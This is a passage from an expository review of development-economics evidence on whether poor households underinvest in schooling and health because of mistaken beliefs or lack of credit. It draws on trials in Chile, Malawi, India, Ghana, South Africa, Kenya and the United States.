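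Chile provides a more direct test of whether averages mislead. Colleges there admit students largely by exam score, so applicants just above a cut-off enter a different degree from those just below it, although the two groups are otherwise nearly identical. Hastings and colleagues compared the difference in the groups' later earnings with the difference that the published averages would predict, and the two matched one for one. The averages were therefore a good guide to how a different degree would affect these applicants' earnings. But the comparison is between degrees, so it does not show what a 14-year-old would gain by staying in school.

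### Mistakes that cancel out

Dizon-Ross's trial in Malawi avoids much of this problem because it gave parents information about their own children. Schools already sent home report cards, but many parents could not read or interpret them. On average, parents' estimates of their children's test performance were off by more than one standard deviation. When asked which of two of their children was the better pupil, a third of parents chose the wrong one.

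Errors like these can leave the average belief correct. Dizon-Ross describes them with the slope of a line that relates what parents believe, α, to the child's true performance, a:

slope = corr(α, a) × sd(α) / sd(a)

Here corr is the correlation between beliefs and true performance, and sd is the standard deviation, which measures how widely each varies. If parents knew their children's true performance, the slope would be 1. If the correlation is 0.4 and the standard deviations are equal, the slope is 0.4. A typical parent then believes that a child who scores 30 points above average is only 12 points above, and that a child 30 points below is only 12 below. As a result, parents invest too little in the strong child and too much in the weak one, by their own standards.

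When Dizon-Ross told parents their children's actual results, they enrolled more of their stronger children and fewer of their weaker ones. Looking only at average enrolment could have missed most of this, because the increases and decreases partly offset each other. Parents also chose textbooks that matched their child's level about three times as closely. Poorer and less educated parents had the least accurate beliefs and revised them the most.

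An average can also mislead in the other direction. Dizon-Ross points out that a message about schooling may raise enrolment just by making parents think about school, even if their beliefs were already accurate. Sending fewer weak pupils to school is an improvement only if parents are right that strong pupils gain more from it.

The Chilean applicants made the same kind of error about degrees. Someone who knows little about a degree will sensibly guess that it pays about as much as others. Suppose the average degree pays 100 and students expect each degree's pay to differ from that average by only 40 percent as much as it really does. They will expect a degree that pays 40 to pay 76, which is 90 percent too high, and a degree that pays 200 to pay 140, which is 30 percent too low. Hastings and colleagues found larger errors. Students heading for the worst-paid tenth of degrees overestimated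 typical earnings by 139 percent, while those heading for the best-paid tenth underestimated them by 41 percent.

Accurate figures should therefore lead students away from the degrees with the lowest returns without changing how many go to college, and they did. Enrolment in the bottom third of degrees by returns fell by 3.3 percent, and by 4.6 percent among students from poor backgrounds. Across all students, predicted earnings rose by 1.4 percent. The effect was small partly because students also cared about other things, such as which institution they attended. Hastings and colleagues estimate that enrolment in students' first-choice degrees would respond 73 percent more strongly to earnings if students had no attachment to particular institutions.

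Even personal information does not always change choices. *Scaling up information interventions in education*, from the Toulouse School of Economics, reports that feedback on their performance changed some students' choices of school in Mexico City, but students from poor backgrounds did not respond on average.

### When the jobs themselves arrive

Students who ignore a message about pay may not believe it, or they may not care about future pay. One way to find out which is to change the pay itself. *The Demand For Schooling*, Jensen's presentation of several studies, describes an experiment in northern India that came close to this. Call centres and similar businesses were growing by 30 to 40 percent a year and offered well-paid jobs to women who had finished secondary school and spoke English. Recruits cost more to find in villages far from Delhi, so recruiters rarely went there.

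Jensen hired eight recruiters and chose 240 such villages. In 80 of them, chosen by lottery, the recruiters helped only women. In another 80 they helped both women and men, and they did not visit the rest. They spent a day or two in each village they visited, where they explained the jobs, ran practice interviews and assessed people's English. They returned one and two years later and offered free support for three years. More than 900 women found work through them.

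Parents responded by keeping their daughters in school longer, without cutting back on their sons' schooling. Jensen measured schooling among children aged 7 to 15, who were mostly too young for the jobs. Their parents were investing for a benefit some years away, which they wouldn't have done if they cared only about the present. The recruiters had not lowered fees, improved schools or made loans. The new wages can't explain much either, since 900 jobs across 160 villages is fewer than six per village.

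At least some of these families, then, had seen little point in educating a daughter who would not get a job that used her schooling, and this, rather than poverty or lack of credit, had held them back. Before the recruiters came, they may have been largely right. The recruiters told families about jobs that already existed and also made those jobs easier to get, so the trial combined new information with a real increase in the return to schooling.

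Other evidence suggests that families respond to real opportunities. Jensen cites Oster and Millett's finding that school enrolment rose by seven to eight percentage points when a call centre opened nearby, and Foster and Rosenzweig's finding that schooling in India increased after the Green Revolution raised returns in agriculture. Neither study was a randomised trial. But real jobs may change beliefs that statistics cannot, because a neighbour's daughter earning a salary is more convincing than a national average presented in a classroom.

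### How far mistaken beliefs go as an explanation

Surveys find mistaken beliefs about pay almost everywhere, but it is easy to overstate what they imply for schooling. Nikolov and Jimi (2020), in *What Factors Drive Individual Misperceptions of the Returns to Schooling in Tanzania?*, report that people in Dar es Salaam underestimate returns by 74 to 79 percent. These figures are for levels of pay. People put the earnings of men with primary schooling 74 percent too low and those of men with secondary schooling 79 percent too low. If secondary schooling raised pay by 40 percent, people with these beliefs would put the gain at about 13 percent. That is still too pessimistic, but they would also underestimate the wages a pupil gives up by staying in school.

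The Mexican estimates have the same ambiguity. A boy who put a graduate's pay 25 percent below the true 6,466 pesos expected about 4,850, almost exactly what men without the diploma earned. If he knew what those men earned, he expected the diploma to add almost nothing to his pay. He had enrolled anyway, so he may have underestimated everybody's pay or gone to school for other reasons.

Mistaken beliefs explain low schooling only where people underestimate the gain from schooling and get more of it once they learn the actual gain. This was true of the better-off Dominican boys and, less certainly, of pupils in Madagascar and urban Peru. But students in Bogotá overestimated the gain, and students in Mexico corrected their estimates of graduates' pay yet graduated at the same rate as before. Misperception therefore causes underinvestment in some places, but the trials do not support it as a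 general explanation. They give stronger evidence that people misjudge particular choices, such as which degree to take or which child to keep in school.

### Why a small effect can still be worth paying for

J-PAL, a research network that runs and reviews randomised trials, estimates that Jensen's Dominican trial produced 0.23 extra years of schooling per $100 spent, or about $435 per extra year. Since the average boy gained 0.20 years, this implies a cost of roughly $87 per boy, which is high for an intervention that only told each boy a few numbers.

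A teacher or a video could deliver the information for much less, so even a tiny effect would be enough. At $2 a pupil, it would match the Dominican trial's cost per extra year of schooling if about one pupil in 220 stayed for one more year. Most trials cannot detect an effect that small, which is less than half a percentage point. In China, the estimates are consistent with anything from a 0.7-point fall in dropout to a 2.9-point rise, so the trial was too small to show whether the lesson was good value or harmful.

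De Hoyos and Avitabile call the Mexican message highly cost-effective because of its effect on maths scores and because it cost almost nothing. A 2015 draft by Hastings and colleagues likewise found that disclosure in Chile produced gains that were small but well above its cost.

Figures per $100 include only the programme's spending, but the pupil's own cost is usually far higher. A Dominican boy who stays in school for another year could lose up to $2,300 in wages, a year's pay for a man with primary schooling. If the measured return holds for him, the extra year raises his later pay by about $234 a year, or roughly 10 percent of the lost wages. If he gains only as much as the boys originally expected, the return is below 1 percent, and the programme has spent $435 persuading him to make a bad investment.

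## How much schooling is lost because families cannot borrow?

Jensen's trial gave Dominican families information but no money, so it could not show whether a loan would have kept the poorer boys in school. Researchers elsewhere have studied what happens when scholarships, grants or loans make it easier for families to pay. Loans are the better test of whether families lack credit, because a grant makes schooling cheaper, while a loan lets the family pay later without changing the price.

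### Why lenders avoid students

A farmer who borrows to buy a pump can offer it as collateral, which the lender can take and sell if the farmer stops paying. A lender cannot repossess an education, so it has only the student's promise to repay out of wages that may be years away. The student may fail the course, earn less than expected or work for cash that no lender can trace.

To address this problem, Chile began a programme in 2006 in which private banks lend students the money for tuition, and the state and the universities guarantee most of the debt. Employers must deduct repayments from wages, and the tax authority can keep a defaulter's refunds. Even so, the default rate was 36 percent in 2011, according to a World Bank estimate cited in *Credit Access and College Enrollment* (Solis, 2013). Banks that lend without such guarantees ask for a guarantor with a good credit record and a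 regular income. More than a third of Chilean workers had informal jobs, and the banks' minimum income ruled out the poorest two-fifths of families.

### Why the income gap does not prove a credit constraint

Children from richer families usually get more schooling, but credit is only one possible reason. They may also be better prepared and keener to study. Suppose every family can borrow, and 60 percent of well-prepared pupils and 20 percent of badly prepared ones go to college, whatever their families earn. If three-quarters of rich pupils and one-quarter of poor pupils are well prepared, 50 percent of the rich and 30 percent of the poor will go, so preparation alone produces a gap of 20 percentage points.

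Sudden changes in income are better evidence, because they cannot reflect how parents raised a child years earlier. Gurgand, Lorenceau and Mélonio (2023), in *Student loans*, cite many studies in which such changes affected children's schooling. But they point out that parents may value education for its own sake, and so would buy more of it when they are richer even if they could borrow freely.

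### A scholarship lottery in Ghana

When Ghana still charged for senior high school, a year's tuition cost about 20 percent of annual income per person. Duflo, Dupas and Kremer (2024), in *The Impact of Secondary School Subsidies on Career Trajectories*, followed 2,064 rural students who had passed the entrance exam and been admitted but had not enrolled. Of these students, 95 percent said money was the main reason. In January 2009, 682 of them won a scholarship by lottery. It paid all tuition and fees for four years, but not materials, transport or meals. GiveWell's 2018 review covered the first eight years of this trial, and the researchers have now followed the students for fifteen years, to an average age of about 32.

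Three-quarters of the scholarship winners enrolled at once, almost four times the rate among the other students. Some of the other families found the money later, but by 2017 only 45 percent of the students without scholarships had finished senior high school, compared with 73 percent of the winners. On average, the winners spent 1.26 more years in secondary school, and in 2013 they scored 0.16 standard deviations higher on a test of practical maths and reading. That average gain in scores includes winners who would have finished school anyway, so it was probably much larger for those who finished only because of the scholarship.

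| | Women without scholarship | Effect on women | Men without scholarship | Effect on men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished senior high school by 2017 | 39.8% | +27.4 points | 49.7% | +28.2 points |
| Test score, standard deviations | – | +0.19 | – | +0.11 |
| Completed a tertiary programme by 2023 | 11.8% | +10.8 points | about 15% | None detected |
| Had a government job in 2023 | 6.7% | +6.7 points | 10.8% | None detected |
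| Earnings over six months, 2023 survey, in cedis | 1,920 | +574 | 4,494 | +89, not significant |

Earnings took much longer to rise, and the researchers found no significant effect for anyone up to 2019. In 2020, women who had won the scholarship earned 24 percent more than those who had not. The gap was 30 percent in 2023, although by then the researchers could no longer reach about a fifth of the sample. Much of the delay came from competition for government jobs, where women earned about three times as much as other working women. Most school graduates hoped to become teachers or nurses, but they first had to get into a tertiary programme, and many spent years trying.

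Repayments on an ordinary loan would have started long before these gains arrived. Most of those who finished school did so in 2012. Chile's bank loans would have required them to start repaying about eighteen months later, roughly six years before the women's extra earnings were clearly visible.

### A scholarship is also a price cut

The trial shows that fees kept many of these students out of school, but it does not show that they would have borrowed to pay the fees. Duflo and colleagues value the scholarship at 2,328 cedis, about a year's income per person, for a family that would have paid anyway. A student who attended only because of the scholarship still bore about 1,294 cedis in lost earnings and extra expenses. Without the scholarship, senior high school therefore cost about 3,600 cedis in total.

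Suppose a family thinks the schooling is worth 2,000 cedis. It won't pay 3,600, even with a loan at a fair interest rate, because it would have to repay the loan. But it will accept the scholarship, which lowers the cost to 1,294. It enrols its child because the price has fallen, even if it could have borrowed all along.

The students' expectations suggest that many lacked credit. Before the lottery, they expected on average that finishing senior high school would raise their earnings by 276 percent, and anyone who expected such a large gain would have had good reason to borrow for the fees. But just over half expected a gain of less than 100 percent, so for some of them the lower price may have mattered more than the lack of credit.

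These expectations were also far too high. About 70 percent of the students thought they would have a government job by age 25 if they earned a senior high school certificate, but only 6 percent of those who finished had one by 26. Jensen found the opposite mistake in the Dominican Republic. For the men, missing school may not have been underinvestment, since the scholarship has not detectably raised their earnings. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out a normal return, but a loan might have left some of these men in debt for schooling that did not raise their earnings.

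Fujimoto and colleagues (2023) used the trial's results in a model of Ghana's economy and concluded that few families were credit constrained. In their model, most students stay out of school because schooling pays too little, so making it free brings very small gains. Duflo and colleagues reply that the model underestimates the response to free schooling. It predicts an effect a quarter smaller than the trial's, and it predicts that the 2017 national policy would raise enrolment by 10 percent, but the actual rise was over 20 percent. A strong response still doesn't show how many families were credit constrained, because it could also come from the lower price.

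### When more schooling makes people better off

An earlier paper on the trial, Duflo, Dupas and Kremer (2019), in *The Impact of Free Secondary Education*, uses a model to work out when cheaper schooling would help. In simplified form, parents send a child to school if

λΔ̂ > v(y) − v(y − c)

Δ̂ is the gain parents expect in the child's welfare, and λ, which is at most 1, is the weight they put on it. The right side is the parents' own sacrifice, where y is their money, c is the cost of school, and v converts their spending into satisfaction. v is logarithmic up to a spending level of 1, and each unit of spending above that adds one unit of satisfaction. Families can neither save nor borrow.

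Suppose school costs 0.5 and adds 1 to the child's welfare. Parents who have 3 to spend, correct beliefs and λ = 1 give up 0.5 and gain 1, so they pay. Parents who care just as much about their child but have only 0.6 would have to live on 0.1. Their own welfare would fall by ln(0.6/0.1), or 1.79, which is more than the child's gain, so they refuse. The richer parents would also refuse if λ were 0.4, because they would value the child's gain at only 0.4. If λ were 1 and they expected school to add 1 when it added only 0.2, they would pay for a bad investment.

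The model then asks what a government should do if only one thing is wrong and it wants to maximise everyone's welfare.

| The only problem | Best policy in the model |
|---|---|
| Poor families cannot borrow | Transfer money from rich families to poor ones |
| Parents put too little weight on the child's future | Subsidise schooling and tax those parents' incomes |
| Parents overestimate their children's ability | Tax schooling |
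| Parents underestimate their children's ability | Subsidise schooling |
| Graduates compete for a fixed number of well-paid jobs | Subsidise schooling if those jobs are productive enough, otherwise tax it |

A scholarship can raise enrolment in all of these cases, so higher enrolment does not show that families are better off. The last row matters in Ghana because a graduate who wins a government job may only be taking it from someone else. The schooling is then a good investment for the graduate but adds less to the economy than the graduate's extra pay.

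Free schooling for everyone is also an expensive way to reach families that lack credit. Duflo and colleagues estimate that the government would pay for about seven years of schooling for each extra year that students complete, since most students would have attended anyway. In their 2024 paper's simple model, loans to credit-constrained families work better. But that model counts only earnings. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Returns to Secondary Schooling in Ghana* reports that 2.2 percent of the children of women who won scholarships died before age three, compared with 4 percent of other women's children.

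Credit constraints may also explain why the scholarship did more for women's careers. A family that can afford school for only one child may choose a son over a more able daughter, because women are more likely to leave the labour force. The daughter then stays out of school until someone else pays. By the study's rough calculation, about half of the women who finished school because of the scholarship went on to tertiary education, compared with a third of those who would have finished anyway. Among men, the figures were 5 percent and 42 percent.

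### Loans in Chile

Evidence from Chile's loan programmes comes closer to isolating the effect of credit. A year of college cost about 40 percent of the median family's income. Students from all but the richest fifth of families could borrow most of the tuition if they scored at least 475 on the national admission test. Solis compared students who scored just above and just below this cut-off.

Access to loans doubled immediate enrolment, from 18 to 36 percent. Without loans, 15 percent of students from the poorest fifth of families enrolled, compared with 30 percent from the richest fifth. With loans, the figures were 35 and 33 percent. Loans also raised the share of students who reached the third year without a break by 19 percentage points, from under 5 percent among those just below the cut-off. Some students who missed the cut-off retook the test and enrolled later, but the published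 version of the study, Solis (2017), still finds that loans raised the chance of ever enrolling by 50 percent.

These loans were also partly a price cut. One of the two programmes charged interest of only 2 percent above inflation, took 5 percent of a graduate's income and wrote off whatever remained after fifteen years. About half of its borrowers defaulted, and a student who does not expect to repay a loan will treat it like a grant.

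To separate the two effects, Solis looked at a scholarship that covered about 90 percent of tuition for students from the poorest two-fifths of families who scored at least 550. Students on both sides of this second cut-off could borrow, and enrolment was no higher among those who could also get the scholarship. Solis also looked at private universities, where students could use only the more expensive of the two loan programmes. Access to that loan raised enrolment among the poorest students but had little effect on students from the second-richest fifth of families, many of whom could already borrow from banks. Both results suggest that students responded to the credit rather than to a hidden subsidy.

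Later evidence shows that price matters a little. *Whether and What to Study* (De Falco and Reichlin, 2022) covers 2008 to 2014, when Chile opened its grants to more families and institutions. Students who just qualified for a grant were 2.3 percentage points more likely to enrol than those who could only borrow, and 3.2 points more likely in the last three years of that period. These effects are far smaller than the 17 points Solis found for access to loans. But students who qualified for grants had higher scores, and 77 percent of those just below the cut-off enrolled anyway, so there was less room for an increase.

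Gurgand and colleagues cite a study by Bucarey and colleagues that followed the Chilean students into work and found that the loans had no effect on wages, because many who went to university would otherwise have taken good vocational courses. Lack of credit kept these students out of university, but it may not have reduced their income much.

### Loans in South Africa

Gurgand and colleagues studied unsubsidized loans. Eduloan, a private South African company, lent money for university fees at about one percentage point above the banks' reference rate, and approved applicants largely on whether their credit score passed a threshold. Applicants had to have a job and a minimum income, and most were middle class. They borrowed for their own studies or a child's.

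A loan raised enrolment from about 41 percent to 83 percent. The loans carried market interest, so a lower price cannot explain the increase. Borrowers usually had to repay within one or two years, long before a degree could raise the student's pay, so they must have expected to repay out of their current income. They could afford the fees over two years but didn't have the cash when the fees were due. In the terms of the pump example, they were short of liquidity, which a modest loan was enough to provide.

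The whole effect was among women. Men enrolled at about the same rate with or without a loan, perhaps because they could borrow elsewhere or could more easily work and spend less. The researchers found no sign that women gained less from a degree. Banks may have been less willing to lend for women's education, or women may have found it harder to study while short of money, but the researchers could not tell which from the data.

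These results apply to people who had already decided to study and had asked for a loan. The effect would be much smaller in the whole population, which includes people who don't want to go to university or don't qualify.

### Expected returns in Mexico

Kaufmann used the Mexican survey that asked young people for their highest and lowest likely earnings to compare rich and poor students who expected the same gain from college. The poorer students were less likely to enrol and needed a higher expected return before they would go, so lower expected gains alone do not explain why they stay away. Solis reports that poorer students were also more sensitive to direct costs such as fees, which Kaufmann took as a sign of credit constraints.

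Credit constraints would explain this pattern well, because a family that must borrow at a high interest rate needs a higher return from college than one that can use its savings. But a more impatient family, or one that expects its child to struggle at college, would also demand a higher return. The survey accounts for differences in expected earnings but not for these other differences, so it is weaker evidence than the loan cut-offs.

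### The dispute over the United States

Students in the United States can borrow from the federal government, so credit constraints should matter less there. In 2002 Carneiro and Heckman argued that the gap in college attendance between rich and poor mostly reflects differences that arise much earlier, at home and at school. Among teenagers with similar test scores and backgrounds, family income made much less difference to attendance. They concluded that at most about 8 percent of young Americans were constrained in the short run, meaning they were ready for college but could not get the money to go.

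Other economists looked for evidence of credit constraints in the returns to schooling. Card noted that people who get more schooling only because something makes it easier, such as living near a college, often seem to gain more from it than other students. If schooling was such a good investment for them, a lack of credit could explain why they would otherwise have stopped sooner. Cameron and Taber re-examined this argument with a more detailed model and found no evidence of credit constraints. Keane and Wolpin estimated that students did face borrowing limits, but that they responded by working more and spending less rather than giving up college.

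Stinebrickner and Stinebrickner (2008) asked students at Berea College in Kentucky whether they would like to borrow at a fair interest rate, and concluded that credit constraints mattered for some students but that most dropout had other causes. Berea charges no tuition, so the result is weak evidence about people who drop out because of fees or never enrol. In Chile, where fees are high, *Measuring the Effect of Student Loans on College Persistence* reports that students who became eligible for loans after their first year were more likely to return to university.

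Lochner and Monge-Naranjo argue that constraints in the United States have tightened, as college became more expensive and loan limits failed to keep up. Supporting this view, Belley and Lochner found that family income affected schooling more strongly in the late 1990s than in the data Carneiro and Heckman had used. The more recent trend is less clear. Harris and Mills (2024), in *Should College Be “Free”?*, note that advertised prices have risen for decades, but that the prices students pay after grants were roughly flat over the fifteen years to 2021.

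### Grants by lottery in Nebraska and Milwaukee

Two randomised trials tested the effects of offering grants to American students. The grants lowered the price of college as well as increasing students' access to cash.

The Susan Thompson Buffett Foundation offers students from low-income families scholarships that roughly cover tuition and fees at Nebraska's public colleges. For *Marginal Effects of Merit Aid for Low-Income Students*, Angrist, Autor and Pallais (2021) worked with the foundation to assign awards at random among about 8,200 applicants who were neither the strongest nor the weakest. Among those aiming for a four-year college, the award raised the share who earned a bachelor's degree within six years from 64 percent to about 72 percent. Most of the gain came from students who would otherwise have been unlikely to start a four-year program. The award did not raise the number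 of two-year degrees among applicants to two-year colleges.

The average award to a student aiming for a four-year degree cost the foundation $32,250 but raised spending on tuition, books and supplies by only $2,390. The rest mainly replaced money that others would have paid. This fits Carneiro and Heckman's claim that most American students who are ready for college can pay for it somehow, but also shows that a minority give up a degree when they have less help.

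The timing of the money seems to matter. Students in Nebraska learned of the award before they chose a college. Angrist and colleagues contrast this with a Wisconsin programme that gave $3,500 a year to low-income students who had already started a four-year course. That programme did not raise the share who graduated.

Promising students money early can also fail to raise college entry. In Milwaukee, Harris helped design a programme that promised $12,000 for college, enough to make a two-year college free, to every new ninth-grader (aged about 14) in 18 of the city's high schools. Harris had chosen the 18 at random from 36. Over the next eight years, the offer did not raise overall college entry. It probably raised the share of students who earned a two-year degree, but only by half a percentage point.

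To receive the money, students had to finish high school on time with a grade average of at least 2.5 out of 4 and attend 90 percent of classes. Ninth-graders had a mean grade average of 2.2 and attended 81 percent of the time. In an earlier cohort, 16 percent would have qualified, and about two-thirds of those went straight to college without the programme. The promise could therefore have raised immediate college entry by at most about 6 percentage points, unless it helped more students to qualify. Harris and Mills found no improvement in grades, attendance or high school graduation.

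The Milwaukee trial also points to a reason for using grants even where loans are available. In a survey before the programme, half of the students' parents said it was very or extremely wrong to owe money. These families may turn down a loan even for a course whose returns would easily cover it. An economist who sees only that the child did not enrol could mistake the family's dislike of debt for a lack of credit.

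### Where and at what age borrowing limits matter

Borrowing limits appear to matter most when a student has already qualified for a place, the fees are large compared with the family's income and no public loan is available. This was the situation in Chile and for the women in South Africa, where loans doubled enrolment. It was probably true of many families in Ghana too, although the scholarship there lowered the price of schooling as well as the need to borrow, so the two effects cannot be separated. In the United States, where most students can already get grants and federal loans, extra money mainly helps those who are undecided about a four-year degree.

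Even in Ghana, the average loss per child is smaller than the trial's 1.26 years. Duflo and colleagues estimate that free senior high school would add about half a year of schooling per qualified student, because many would enrol anyway. Only about 40 percent of the children who started junior high school passed the exam to qualify, so the gain is roughly 0.2 years per child who started. Access to credit alone would probably add less, since free schooling also lowers the price. But the estimate leaves out children who would study harder for the exam if they knew their families could afford senior high school.

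The other 60 percent could not have used a loan at 17, just as most of Milwaukee's ninth-graders could not use the promised grant. If poverty held these children back, it did so earlier, when their parents might have paid for better teaching, books or time to study. If a family wanted to borrow for a five-year-old's education, the lender would have to wait well over a decade for the child's first wages and would be even less certain how much the child would earn.

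## Do poor households spend too little on health for lack of money or lack of knowledge?

Preventive health products usually cost far less than a year of secondary school, so most families should be able to buy them without a loan, but even a very low price deters many people. Cohen and Dupas (2010), in *Free Distribution or Cost-Sharing?*, tested this with insecticide-treated bed nets, which reduce child deaths by at least 20 percent in parts of Africa where malaria is the leading killer of young children. They randomly set the price that sixteen clinics in western Kenya charged pregnant women for a net. When nets were free, 99 percent of the women took one. At 10 shillings ($0.15), 92 percent did, compared with 82 percent at 20 shillings and 41 percent at 40 shillings, although 40 shillings was a tenth of what the net cost.

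Tarozzi, Mahajan and colleagues cite similar results for other products in *Micro-Loans, Insecticide-Treated Bednets, and Malaria* (2014). When a programme in Kenya asked people to pay a fifth of the cost of deworming drugs, the share taking them fell from 75 to 19 percent. When Kenyans were offered a water disinfectant at half price, only about 10 percent bought it.

Lack of money, lack of knowledge and present bias can each explain why a woman would refuse to buy a bed net but accept a free one. Suppose she would value the net at 80 shillings if she were well informed, had enough cash and had no present bias. She would refuse to pay 40 shillings if she had only 30, if she thought the net was less than half as effective as it is, or if present bias made her value future benefits at less than half their worth (β below 0.5). The share of women who buy at each price measures their willingness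 to pay, but we can't use it alone to identify which of these causes keeps it low.

The women who refused do not seem to have had less to gain from a net than those who paid 40 shillings. The women who paid were no more anaemic than other patients in the area, and anaemia is a common sign of malaria in pregnancy. When researchers visited 226 of the women at home, those with free nets were no less likely to be using them than those who had paid, though this comparison is imprecise because few of the women visited had paid the highest price.

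Some of the refusals may still have been reasonable. In another trial in western Kenya, families within 300 metres of villages given nets benefited as much as the villagers did, because the nets reduced the spread of malaria. A woman whose neighbours use nets has less need of her own, and she has no reason to pay for the protection her net gives them. A community can therefore have too few nets even if nobody in it is underinvesting.

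Because the nets were well advertised and the benefits of using them are high, Cohen and Dupas conclude that the women were short of credit or savings. This argument by elimination does not rule out present bias, because their trial changed the price of the net but not when the women had to pay.

### Bed nets on credit

Tarozzi and colleagues kept the price of bed nets high but let households pay later. They worked with BISWA, a micro-lender in Orissa, a poor state in eastern India, and randomly divided 141 villages into three equal groups. BISWA's clients in the first group received free nets, those in the second could buy nets with a one-year loan at 20 percent interest, and those in the third were offered neither. The nets on sale cost 173 to 259 rupees, or three to five days' farm wages. More than half of the households had said it would be difficult or impossible for them to borrow 500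 rupees.

Despite the price, 52 percent of the households offered loans bought at least one net, and only ten of the 309 buyers paid cash. In the villages with free nets, 96 percent of households took at least one. Households with more malaria were more likely to buy. A household where everyone who was tested had malaria was 20 percentage points more likely to buy than one where nobody did. Families therefore seem to have had some idea of the benefit.

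In 2012, the researchers offered nets for cash in 40 villages to find out how many households would buy without a loan. Only 10.8 percent bought one, even though these nets were better, with insecticide that lasts for years, and sold at about half the market price. Villagers in both years had heard a similar talk about malaria and how to use nets, so a lack of general knowledge does not explain why 52 percent bought with a loan and only 11 percent without one.

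But the two sales took place more than four years apart, and the risk of malaria may have changed in between. The loans were also partly a price cut, since households repaid only 64 percent of what they owed, according to J-PAL's *Adoption of Insecticide Treated Bednets among Poor Households in Orissa, India*. In the cash villages, a 20 percent higher price halved the share of households that bought. If buyers on credit had expected to repay only 64 percent, this sensitivity to price could explain between a quarter and all of the gap, depending on how one extrapolates. However, field workers had warned that BISWA would treat default on a net like default on any other loan, so buyers had reason to expect to pay in full.

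Tarozzi and colleagues also considered whether people liked the loans because of present bias. They asked respondents to choose between smaller, earlier rewards and larger, later ones. Those who became more patient when both dates moved further away, which is a sign of present bias, were no more likely to buy a net or to choose credit over cash. However, only ten buyers paid cash, so a difference in how people paid would have been very hard to detect.

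It is less clear how much the households that did not buy nets were losing. A year after the sale, blood tests found malaria in 18 percent of people in the comparison villages and in 22 to 23 percent in the two groups with nets, a difference that could easily be chance. Yet people in both groups with nets reported over 40 percent fewer episodes of malaria than people in the comparison villages. Such reports are unreliable, since only 28 of the 63 people who said they had recently had malaria tested positive.

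Both results could be correct. Where malaria is common, many people carry the parasite without feeling ill, and a net may prevent enough bites to make illness rarer without keeping people free of infection. J-PAL's summary suggests that there were too few nets, and that people used them too little, to have a larger effect. Only about 20 percent of households in each village were eligible for the offers. The night before the survey, people used 45 percent of the free nets and 31 percent of those sold on credit.

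If the reports are accurate, the average household offered a loan saved about 269 rupees in treatment costs and lost earnings over six months, roughly the price of the nets it had bought, so refusing a net would be serious underinvestment. If the blood tests are more accurate, many of those who refused may have lost little.

### Loans for clean water

A tank or a piped connection costs much more than a net, so credit should matter more. Jack, Kremer and colleagues studied loans to Kenyan dairy farmers for tanks that collect rainwater. Some farmers could use the tank itself as collateral, so they needed less of their own money to get a loan. About two-thirds of the additional loans increased investment in water storage. Households gained better access to water, children spent less time on tasks such as fetching it, and more girls were enrolled in school.

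The lender later let borrowers use the tank as collateral for 75 percent of the loan, but not for 96 percent. The researchers calculated that 96 percent would have been better for the lender and borrowers combined, but the lender would have earned less. A lender acting sensibly in its own interest can therefore leave some worthwhile investments unfunded.

A trial in Morocco involved loans for piped water, but it offers weaker evidence about credit because every household in the study could apply for a loan. Devoto, Duflo and colleagues (2013), in *Happiness on Tap*, report that making it easier to buy a private connection on credit improved households' quality of life. As Tarozzi and colleagues point out, the trial varied the information and advice that households received, so it shows what such help can do when credit is already available.

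### Warnings that changed behaviour

Other health decisions depend less on cash, and some have changed when people learned something specific. *Do Teenagers Respond to HIV Risk Information?* (Dupas 2011) compared two kinds of HIV education in 328 Kenyan primary schools. The official curriculum described the average risk and urged pupils to abstain from sex until marriage. A lottery chose half of the schools for teacher training in this curriculum. Their teachers talked about HIV more often, and their pupils later scored higher on questions about it. But girls at these schools were just as likely to start having children as girls at the other schools, and Dupas used childbearing as a sign of unprotected sex.

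A second lottery chose 71 of the schools for a single 40-minute visit to the eighth grade. A project officer showed a short film about older men who offer girls gifts in return for sex, then wrote on the blackboard the HIV rates in a nearby city. The rate was about 4 percent for boys aged 15 to 19, 28 percent for men aged 25 to 29 and 32 percent for men in their thirties. Before the visit, only 29 percent of the girls knew that men over 25 were more likely to be infected than teenage boys.

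Within about a year, 5.4 percent of girls at schools without the visit had started childbearing. The visit reduced this share by 1.5 percentage points, or 28 percent, though the estimate is significant only at the 10 percent level. The decrease was in pregnancies by men more than five years older than the girls. Boys reported more sexual activity than before, but pregnancies by boys of the girls' own age did not increase. Girls seem to have switched to younger partners, and they reported using condoms more often.

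Dupas did not measure HIV infections, so the effect on health has to be inferred from pregnancies and reported behaviour. The girls also had something to lose by changing partners, because in 70 percent of the teenage pregnancies at schools without the visit, the man had been giving the girl money regularly, and older men were more likely to marry a girl who became pregnant. The girls changed partners anyway, which suggests that not knowing the risk had affected the choices of at least some of them.

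Telling households the results of water tests has had similar effects. Dupas cites a study by Madajewicz and colleagues in Bangladesh, in which households were more likely to switch wells if they were told that theirs contained unsafe levels of arsenic. In India, Jalan and Somanathan found that households were more likely to start purifying their water after learning that it was contaminated.

The successful messages helped people choose between realistic options. A girl choosing between two partners, or a family choosing between two wells, needs to know how much riskier one is than the other. A warning that "anyone can give you HIV" makes every partner look dangerous and gives a girl no reason to prefer one to another. Her only safe option is then to give up sex, a much larger change than choosing someone younger. Similarly, giving students in Chile figures on each degree changed which one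 they chose but not how many went to college.

Dupas's two programmes also differed in how they were delivered. The pupils' own teachers taught one, while a visitor showed a film in the other, and the film may have persuaded girls as well as informing them. The comparison therefore cannot show how much of the effect came from the infection rates.

### A cookstove that pays for itself

The Orissa trial varied credit and the Kenyan school trial varied information, but neither varied both. In Nairobi's poor settlements, Berkouwer and Dean came closer with an experiment that crossed loans with efforts to make people think about what they would gain. The 1,018 participants, 95 percent of them women, cooked on traditional charcoal stoves.

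The product was a better-insulated stove that cost $40 in shops. It burns the same charcoal and needs no new cooking skills. It cut a household's charcoal spending by 39 percent, or $2.28 a week, which comes to $237 over the stove's two-year warranty. This is a return of 295 percent a year, many times higher than the pump's. The researchers asked people about their spending by text message every three days. To check the answers, they gave each household a bucket for its ash, and the weight of the ash fell by 38 percent. The savings were just as large a year later.

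Almost all of this measured return is money saved on fuel. People with the new stove also reported fewer symptoms such as coughs, but the researchers couldn't take physical measurements because of the pandemic, and they left health out of their total. The trial is therefore a better test of why people pass up a profitable purchase than of why they neglect their health. Households can notice charcoal savings within days, but they can't see the cases of malaria that a bed net prevents.

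### How the experiment worked

Berkouwer and Dean needed to know the highest price each person would pay, which buyers normally have a reason to understate. They therefore drew a random price between one cent and $29.99 for each person and sealed it in an envelope. Each person then stated the most she would pay. She bought the stove at the envelope price if it was no higher than the amount she had stated, and otherwise could not buy it.

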